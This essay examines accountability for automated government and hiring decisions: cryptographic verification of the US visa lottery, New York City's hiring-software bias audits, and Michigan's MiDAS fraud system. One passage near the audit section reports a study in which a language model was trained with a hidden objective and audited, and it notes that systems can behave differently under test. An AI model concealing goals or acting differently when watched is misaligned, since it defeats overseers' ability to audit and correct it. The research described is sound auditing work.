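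The department can publish a commitment to the lottery program in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, months before the draw. The publication date then proves that the program existed by that day. If the department ran different software in the draw, its commitments would not match, and the mismatch would expose the kind of version switching that has happened with voting machines.

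Commitments alone don't stop an agency from committing to nonsense, or from claiming to have lost the key when a court asks for the document. Observers would know that it had misbehaved, but not how. A court could assume the worst, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence, but the entrants still wouldn't know whether the draw was fair.

### A seed that nobody controls

A programmer can make a random program repeatable by replacing its supply of random numbers with a single number, called the seed. The program calculates its other numbers from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same draw. But this creates a security risk, because anyone who can choose the seed can also choose the winners. Even professional lotteries face this kind of risk. An employee of an American lottery association went to prison after he installed software on the machine that drew the numbers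 and used its output to buy winning tickets.

The department could obtain a seed by drawing numbered balls in public, as state lotteries do, or take it from a service that regularly publishes random numbers, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). None of these sources is beyond suspicion. A cheat can chill some of the balls and pick them out by touch. A draw can also be unfair without tampering, as in the 1969 US military draft lottery, which gave men born in some months worse odds than others. Some people distrust NIST's numbers because the National Security Agency very probably planted a back door in a random-number generator that NIST had approved. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources.

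A toy draw shows how mixing works. Five people enter for two visas. They can finish in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120, different orders, so a seed from 0 to 119 is enough to choose one:

1. The agency publishes commitments to its program, to the numbered list of entrants (1 Ana, 2 Ben, 3 Chidi, 4 Dina, 5 Emil), and to a secret number from 0 to 119. It has picked 110.
2. At a public ceremony, an outsider draws one of 120 numbered balls and gets 103.
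3. The agency reveals its number and the key to that commitment. The seed is the sum of the two numbers, minus 120 if the sum is 120 or more: 110 + 103 − 120 = 93.
4. The program divides the seed repeatedly to decide how many names to skip:

```
93 ÷ 24 = 3, remainder 21    skip 3 names, take Dina
21 ÷ 6  = 3, remainder 3     skip 3 of those left, take Emil
 3 ÷ 2  = 1, remainder 1     skip 1, take Ben
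 1 ÷ 1  = 1                  skip 1, take Chidi
                             only Ana is left
```

Dina and Emil win. Each divisor is the number of ways to order the people still waiting, which is 24 for four people, 6 for three, and 2 for two.

The agency could not have arranged this result without the outsider's help. Each of the 120 balls leads to a different seed, whatever secret number the agency picks, so drawing a ball fairly makes all 120 orders equally likely. If the outsider rigs the draw, the orders are still equally likely, provided the agency picked its number at random and the outsider doesn't know it.

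The agency also has to commit to the list before the ceremony. Seed 93 always puts the fourth name first, so an agency still free to rearrange the list afterwards could move its favourite to fourth place.

The agency can still cheat. After the ball comes out, only the agency knows what the seed will be, so if it dislikes the result, it can claim to have lost the key and ask for a new draw. Bicorn, a protocol that Choi describes, addresses this problem by using commitments that let a number be recovered even when the person who chose it refuses to reveal it.

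A real lottery has far too many possible orders to number each one. Its program would shuffle the entries with a cryptographic generator and a much longer seed, but the argument for mixing is the same.

### Proving the result without showing the names

Ana now knows the seed, but not the program or the other entrants, so she has to trust the agency's claim that seed 93 put her last. The agency can use a zero-knowledge proof to show her that the draw came from running the sealed program on the sealed list, without revealing either.

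The idea is easiest to see in a puzzle about maps, a version of the colouring problem that *The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law review article, uses as one of its two illustrations. Paula claims that she can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Victor wants proof, but Paula wants to keep her colouring secret. They proceed as follows:

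1. Paula swaps the colours at random, for example by turning everything red to blue, blue to green and green to red. She then gives Victor a separate commitment to the colour of each country.
2. Victor chooses one border.
3. Paula opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and Victor checks that their colours differ.
4. They start again with a new random swap.

If Paula is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with ten borders, Victor has at least a one in ten chance of finding it in each round, so the chance that she gets through 200 rounds without being caught is less than one in a billion. But Victor learns nothing about her colouring, because she shuffles the colours before each round and he sees only two different ones.

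This applies beyond maps because the colouring problem is NP-complete, like the 3-SAT problem that Katz and colleagues translated into neural networks. Any claim that someone could check quickly, given the right evidence, can therefore be turned into a map that has a valid colouring only if the claim is true. One such claim is that the sealed program, run on the sealed list with seed 93, gives the sealed result. The evidence for it is the program, the list, the result and the keys. Practical systems use equations instead of maps. They also replace Victor's choices with a fingerprint of the commitments, so the agency can publish a single proof for everyone to check.

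For each decision, Kroll and colleagues want commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, along with a proof that applying the rule to the inputs gives the outcome. If every decision refers to the same commitment for the rule, everyone can see that the agency used one rule throughout. The proof also shows that the agency could open its commitments when it made them, so they can't be meaningless data. A court can still order the agency to reveal the contents later.

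The same method can prove facts about the rule. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her recorded sex had been different. The lender would run its secret scoring program twice, once with each value, and prove that both runs gave the same score.

Like the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, these proofs have a trusted base. Some kinds need a one-time set-up that uses secret random values. *On Deploying Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs* warns that anyone who learned those values could prove false statements without detection. It describes how several parties can share the set-up so that it is secure if at least one of them is honest. The mathematics can also be wrong. In 2019 the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' transactions, disclosed an error in Zcash's original proof system that experts had overlooked for years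 and that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins.

### What would the proof have shown in 2011?

If the department had used the whole scheme in 2011, it would have committed to the faulty program and correctly proved that this program, applied to the committed entries, had produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues leave it to an oversight body to check whether the committed code follows the law, so someone competent would still have had to read or test the program.

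The redesign would have made that testing easier. A program that takes a seed should pick different winners when the seed changes, so anyone who ran the faulty program with two seeds would have got the same winners twice and known at once that something was wrong. But this test helps only if someone thinks to run it, and the department's testers had not thought to check the order.

Procedural regularity does not make a rule good either. Robodebt applied one averaging rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and the government could have published a valid proof that it had followed that rule for every unlawful debt. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar tools for government access to encrypted data under rules that may be secret. The problem is greater if they are, because the public could verify that officials had obeyed the rules but could not judge whether the rules were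 acceptable.

The inputs may also be false. If a clerk enters the wrong country of birth for Ben, the agency will commit to that country and prove that it processed the data correctly. Horizon could have produced valid proofs about four deliveries of £8,000 when only one had taken place.

The list of entrants is the hardest part of a lottery to verify, though omissions are relatively easy to detect. The department can combine the fingerprints of all entries in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. With 15 million entries, each entrant needs only 24 other fingerprints to check that the list includes her entry.

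But Ana's check doesn't show whether the other entrants exist. At odds of 1 in 150, an insider who adds 150 invented entries can expect one of them to win, and could then give the place to anyone. The proof would still be valid, because the draw treated the invented entries like the real ones. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest borrowing methods from research on secure electronic voting, where officials have to show that nobody has added fake ballots. Somebody would still have to establish which entries came from real people.

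Most entrants also lack the knowledge to check a zero-knowledge proof, so they would have to rely on software or on experts who had examined it. This is still better than trusting the department, because entrants can choose whom to rely on, and a single competent critic can expose a false proof to everyone.

### Cost and use

Proving that a program ran correctly takes far more computing than running it. This hardly matters for a short eligibility rule, but it is a serious obstacle for machine learning. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported in *zkGPT* that they had cut the proving time for GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly a hundredth as many weights, to under 25 seconds, compared with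 the fraction of a second GPT-2 normally takes to run.

Suppose an employer screens 10,000 applications by running a model of 13 billion weights once on each. At 15 minutes per proof, a single machine would need about 104 days to prove every decision. The employer could instead publish commitments to all 10,000 decisions and then use a public seed to pick 100 of them for proof, which would take 25 hours. If it had secretly used another model for 5% of the applicants, the chance that all 100 proofs would miss this is about 0.6%. But if it had used the other model for only one applicant, the sample would miss her 99% of the time.

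These proofs also work with whole numbers, so developers first have to round a model's weights. The employer must use the rounded model to make its decisions. Otherwise, the proof describes a slightly different model from the one in use. The verified networks whose guarantees failed on real hardware had a similar problem.

Outside research, zero-knowledge proofs are used mainly in cryptocurrencies. In 2025 Google began adding them to its Wallet app so that people can prove to an organisation that they are over a certain age without revealing their date of birth. Kroll and colleagues instead want organisations to prove facts to the people they make decisions about. There is no well-documented case of a public agency doing this for benefits, visas or jobs.

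The simpler parts of the design have been in use for much longer. A committee chooses the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The task force picks the committee's voting members at random, using a method it published in 2004. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and announce which future public numbers, such as lottery results, will seed the selection. Once those numbers appear, anyone can repeat the calculation. The volunteers accept that their names are public, so the organisers don't need a zero-knowledge proof.

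The State Department can't publish its entrants' names, but it could commit to its program and entries, set the random seed in public, and let an auditor who is bound to secrecy repeat the draw. This would prevent officials from running the draw many times and choosing a result, and it would take much less work than a zero-knowledge proof. Entrants would have to trust the auditor to be competent and independent, and to look for faults like the missing shuffle as well as repeat the calculation.

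## New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires outside auditors to check hiring software for bias. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, no other government had required such audits for commercial decision software. An auditor of the visa lottery could repeat the draw and compare the winners, but hiring software has no such benchmark because nobody knows for certain which applicants would have done the job best. The city's auditors instead compare how often the software favours people of different sexes and races.

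### Which tools the law covers

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two conditions for hiring software to require an audit. First, the software must produce a prediction or classification, such as a score for a candidate's fit for the job, and a computer must at least partly determine which inputs matter and how much. Second, the employer must rely on the result alone, weight it more than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

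The law covers a hiring tool if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but it doesn't cover the same software if the employer weights all three equally. The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to searching a database for people who haven't applied.

The employer has to make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The vendor has no such duty, though it can arrange one audit for many customers, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

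Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. It does not have to offer them another way to apply, or change anything if the audit shows a large gap between groups, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

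### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group it selects most often:

```
men:    400 apply, 200 advance    200 ÷ 400 = 50%
women:  300 apply, 126 advance    126 ÷ 300 = 42%

impact ratio for men:    50% ÷ 50% = 1.00
impact ratio for women:  42% ÷ 50% = 0.84
```

If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Black women. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. A ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether the tool discriminates.

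The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In one example in the city's own rule, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one below 0.8 among 14 combined groups. If one more woman had advanced, it would have been 0.90.

Another example has only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of them score above the median, and this 75% rate is tied for the highest of any group. If the fourth had swapped scores with an Asian man above the median, the group's rate would have been 100%. The ratio for white men would then have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35, even though their scores were unchanged, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

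Chance can mislead an auditor in both directions. Suppose a tool advances half of a large group. A fair tool gives each member of a small group the same 50% chance, while a biased one gives them 30%, a true ratio of 0.6:

| Members of the small group | Fair tool gets a ratio below 0.8 | Biased tool gets 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 17% | 35% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |

The auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. The four men are 2.4% of the 168 people in the example, so the auditor must include their ratio. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio of a group of 1,900, even though it would be quite precise.

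### What the audit leaves out

A tool that picked candidates at random would do very well in these audits, because with enough applicants, every group would advance at about the same rate and every ratio would be close to 1. The audits don't measure how often a tool rates people correctly or whether its scores relate to how well people do the job.

Validity also matters in court. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose tool disadvantages a protected group may have to show that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that a less discriminatory method would not work. The city's audit does not collect evidence on any of these points.

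The audits also don't cover disability or age. A tool that marks down people whose disability makes them speak slowly, or one that rejects everyone over 55, could still have perfect ratios for sex and race. *Null Compliance* mentions a hiring program that automatically screened out all older applicants and led to a settlement with federal regulators in 2023.

The audit can also miss what the employer does with a score. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 men and 500 women score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the top 100, who are 80 men and 20 women. That is 8% of the men and 2% of the women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

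Combining jobs can hide as much. The city lets employers pool their data, even if they hire for different positions, as long as each contributes its own records or is new to the tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse** | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| **Reception** | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| **Both together** | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

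*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring this difference between combined ratios and those for each position. Auditors have complained too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe building audit software at their firm, Eticas. They list the law's data requirements, its choice of groups and its metrics among the problems they met, and hope other cities and states will write better rules.

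### Searching for the audits

To find out how many employers had complied, researchers asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The researchers picked 391 employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

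Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study cannot establish that employers are disobeying the law en masse, though it looks that way. If the students found no audit for an employer, that employer might not use such a tool, might give its score too little weight for the law to apply, might have posted the report where they didn't look, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs.

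The sample leans towards employers of university graduates. The students also never submitted applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The 18 posted audits included 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. These figures may understate the problem because employers did not publish every audit. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing industry for a companion study, and some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down its report before the students began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

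Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff's lawyers. The researchers cannot prove that this incentive explains the high ratios, but their evidence is consistent with it.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the posted audits of 32 companies, where the department had found only one.

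Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They work for a firm that sells such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their totals match those of DLA Piper. Nobody has fully investigated the potential violations. All of them come from companies known to have published an audit, so they provide no information about companies that published none.

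The department had relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which candidates are unlikely to know if their employer broke the law by not notifying them.

In testimony on a city bill, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said it had not received a significant number of complaints and that it took an "education-first approach". Given the misdirected calls, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

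Accounts differ on how much more the department could have done. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

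### New laws and a new commissioner

An amendment to New York State's Human Rights Law, signed on 19 December 2025, expressly lets people sue over a practice with a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, by contrast, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The state amendment makes a bad audit result legally riskier for employers, which gives them a stronger reason both to fix a biased tool and to keep the result off their websites.

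The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. According to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the department and two other city agencies declared on 1 October that no organisation can avoid responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm.

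WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, with the same requirements as before for an annual audit, publication and notice. The new staff could repeat the calculations in posted audits, which would address some of the Comptroller's criticism, but they would still need a way to find employers that have posted nothing.

### What an auditor can learn with more access

An auditor can calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet of past results without trying the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Null Compliance* reports that employers and their auditors usually cannot examine the vendor's underlying system and training data.

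Suppose a tool that ranks résumés advances fewer women because it marks down career breaks. The spreadsheet would show the gap between men and women but not the reason. An auditor with black-box access could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a two-year break and see that the one with the break scores lower, but only an auditor who already suspected career breaks would try this.

An auditor with white-box access to a simple model could directly read the weight it gives to career breaks. With the same access to a large neural network, the auditor can calculate which changes to a résumé would alter the score most, and use this to search for harmful cases instead of guessing them.

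Design records can explain why the tool behaves this way, using facts that don't appear in the model's weights. They might show that the vendor trained the tool to predict how long employees stay, using data from a company where few people returned after having children. They might also show that the vendor noticed the gap during its own testing and sold the tool anyway.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that white-box access allows stronger tests and better explanations of a model's behaviour, while documents, training data and internal test results help auditors trace a problem to its source. Companies object that this could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on secure premises or through a restricted connection, under legal agreements like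 those in other industries. For narrow questions, a zero-knowledge proof could sometimes replace disclosure.

Later experimental evidence supports this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment tested only one model, with a planted fault, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

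A system may also behave differently when someone tests it, as Volkswagen's emissions software did when it detected a laboratory test. Local Law 144 helps guard against this because it normally requires auditors to use records of real decisions, which the tool made outside of any test.

### The case for audits

Even an audit based on a spreadsheet can find a difference between the rates at which men and women advance, which no rejected candidate can see. In the first example, 174 of the 300 women don't advance, and each knows only about her own rejection. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, 24 more women would have advanced, but nobody could identify which ones.

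Such an audit also needs only the past results and a definition of the groups, not a full specification. A gap between groups gives the employer, a regulator or a court a specific question to investigate, though it doesn't settle whether the tool is unfair.

### Audit-washing

Critics fear that weak audits will make bad systems look trustworthy. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu discussed this danger and argued that audits need clear standards for who conducts them, what they examine and how.

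In 2021, for example, HireVue, whose software assesses job interviews, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments to work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered only one specific use and had not examined the features that worried critics most, such as the analysis of candidates' faces. The auditor may have carefully examined the narrow question it was given, but HireVue's announcement suggested a much broader finding.

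Under New York City's rules, an employer can truthfully announce that its hiring tool has had an independent bias audit. Few candidates will realise that the auditor did not have to check whether the tool works or how it treats disabled people.

One remedy is to make auditors more independent. The city bars them from having a stake in the employer or vendor, but it lets the company being audited choose and pay them, so an auditor who reports problems may not be hired again.

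*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

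The city could assign and pay auditors in the same way, funded by a levy on employers that use hiring software. Repeating a sample of audits would be harder than measuring a chimney's emissions twice, because the second auditor would also depend on the employer having kept complete records.

Another remedy is a common standard. The city has set no requirements for statistical significance or for the invented test data that auditors may use when real data are scarce. A standard could close gaps in the current audits by requiring a margin of error for every ratio, separate results for each type of job, and a comparison at the employer's actual cutoff score. It could also require evidence that the score predicts job performance, though this would make the audits much more expensive.

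California has chosen to register auditors. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, began as a 2025 bill under which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and the public could report their misconduct. A register helps buyers and regulators identify auditors with poor records, but it cannot by itself broaden a narrow audit or show which employers should have commissioned an audit.

To find those employers, New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the result. A missing declaration would be a violation anyone could see. A rejected candidate would still need another remedy, because Local Law 144 gives her no right to have a person reconsider her application, however low the tool's impact ratio is.

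## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and human review

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to find fraud, set penalties and collect the money. People accused of fraud could ask for a person to reconsider, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed. Staff took part in some cases, and the agency later re-examined both those cases and the fully automated ones. The results allow a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement, although they are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

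### From a discrepancy to a debt

The system was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It cost $47 million, and FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) cites a state report saying that its designers meant it to run without human intervention. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process:

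1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.
3. If she didn't reply in time, the system recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same result, even if she wrote that she had not meant to give false information.
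4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. The agency could also take part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. These rules treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of intent.

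Claimants often had ordinary reasons for not answering the agency's questionnaires. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not reply, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she used to delete the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud.

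Some discrepancies came from averaging, as in Robodebt. Khadija Cole's file showed wages of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which suggests that someone had divided a quarter's pay by 13. The system calculated an overpayment of $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that amount. Cole says she never received a questionnaire, although she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

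### What the agency found when it looked again

The agency first reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and overturned 20,965 of them. The 93% error rate reported by the Associated Press (2017) and others comes from this review. Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), mistakenly credits the figure to the state's Auditor General.

The final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that went to an investigator:

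| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures suggest, but don't establish, that investigators halved the error rate. The agency did not explain how it chose cases for referral, so the referred cases may have been stronger to begin with. The review also left out every case that an investigator had cleared.

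The published results are compatible with investigators having caught most of the errors in the cases referred to them, or none. Suppose 1,000 referred cases started with the same 85% error rate as the automated ones, and investigators confirmed all 150 frauds. If 44% of the findings they confirmed were wrong, they approved about 118 false accusations and caught the other 732, or 86%. But if 44% of the referred cases were wrong from the start, investigators could have produced the same figure by approving every case.

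It is also unclear how much people did in the "staff" cases. In May 2017 the agency put the number of cases with some staff involvement at about 28,000, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants. The log showed that an employee had opened her cases, but the later changes were marked "batch", the system's label for automatic steps, and came seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Even when staff decided a case, they could use the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

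In most of the reversed cases, the agency still found that the claimant had been overpaid, but decided that she had not intended to commit fraud. That difference is large for the accused, because the penalty could be four times the overpayment and some people faced prosecution. According to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017), the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. At a 44% reversal rate, investigators had handled about 9,900 unsupported fraud findings.

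### Damages and immunity

A settlement in an earlier federal lawsuit required the agency to suspend collection and review its findings, but claimants also wanted damages. One of them, Grant Bauserman, had appealed a $19,910 demand online before the deadline. The agency took his tax refund anyway and only later declared the demand void and returned the money. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people in his position could sue the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

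The federal case brought by Cahoo and the others went less well for claimants. In 2019 an appeals court let it proceed on the allegation that the agency had cut off benefits without a hearing. By June 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had lost no current benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. According to the opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), no earlier case had clearly established that such notices, followed by several levels of appeal, were inadequate. The court therefore granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional. It did so even though one claimant, Michelle Davison, testified that she learned of the finding only when her tax refund disappeared.

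### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers may defer to the machine. Psychologists use the term automation bias for when people accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnosis, against 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which included checking its output, so training did not remove the problem. The study was small and used written cases instead of patients.

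Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Other experiments found no special deference to computers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands identical advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. In three studies with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The participants in the third study were civil servants, who took part soon after a Dutch scandal over false accusations of benefit fraud, which may have made them wary. Taken together, the results suggest that reviewers may give too much weight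 to any confident recommendation. Reviewers who received advice from a senior colleague instead of MiDAS could have had a similar problem.

Michigan's agency gave its staff further reasons to agree with the system. CSG, a consulting firm that advised it on fraud detection, recommended reversing a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also proposed that examiners review the system's recommended decisions and send any disagreement to a manager for approval. That is better than no review, but examiners who have to justify only their disagreements will learn to agree. The agency also benefited financially from penalties. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the fund that received them grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

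Staff who noticed a problem often couldn't act on it. The official who ran the collections unit had no power to stop collecting a debt, according to the district court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When claimants called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy unit, testified that he had advised the agency's director to change or drop the fraud rules, but that nobody followed his advice.

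### Two minutes a case

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 flagged cases and two minutes for each, a total of just over four working days. Suppose also that 850 of the flags are wrong, the rate for Michigan's automated findings. What she can find depends on the causes of the errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists them for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. Applied to the 850 errors, the shares are as follows:

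| Cause of the error | Share | Cases | How to discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | 612 | Get weekly figures from the employer |
| Claimant had more information | 15% | 128 | Contact the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 64 | Reread the file |
| No overpayment | 5% | 42 | Check the calculation |
| Appeals body returned the case | 0.5% | 4 | Wait for an appeal |

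A reviewer who only has time to read the file can find at most the 64 cases with late information and the 42 with no overpayment. If she clears those 106 and approves the other 894 findings, 744 of the findings she approved are still wrong. The error rate has fallen from 85% to 83%. More careful reading would not help much, because her file contains the same averaged wages that the computer used.

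A proper investigation, with calls to the employer and the claimant, might take half an hour. Investigating all 1,000 cases would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks. In the four days available, she could investigate 66 cases chosen at random and expect to find about 56 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the whole batch's error rate would then be about 74% to 92%. She would also see that most of the errors came from averaging. These findings wouldn't clear the other 934 people, but they would be ample reason to stop collecting from them.

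### The legal duty to involve a person

The law professor Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automated benefit systems had combined making rules with deciding cases, which American law treats separately. Programmers translating policy into code could change the policy without public notice or comment. In Colorado, they had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron also warned that officials supervising such systems would trust them too much. She proposed that agencies keep an audit trail for each decision, train officials about automation bias, and require hearing officers to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer.

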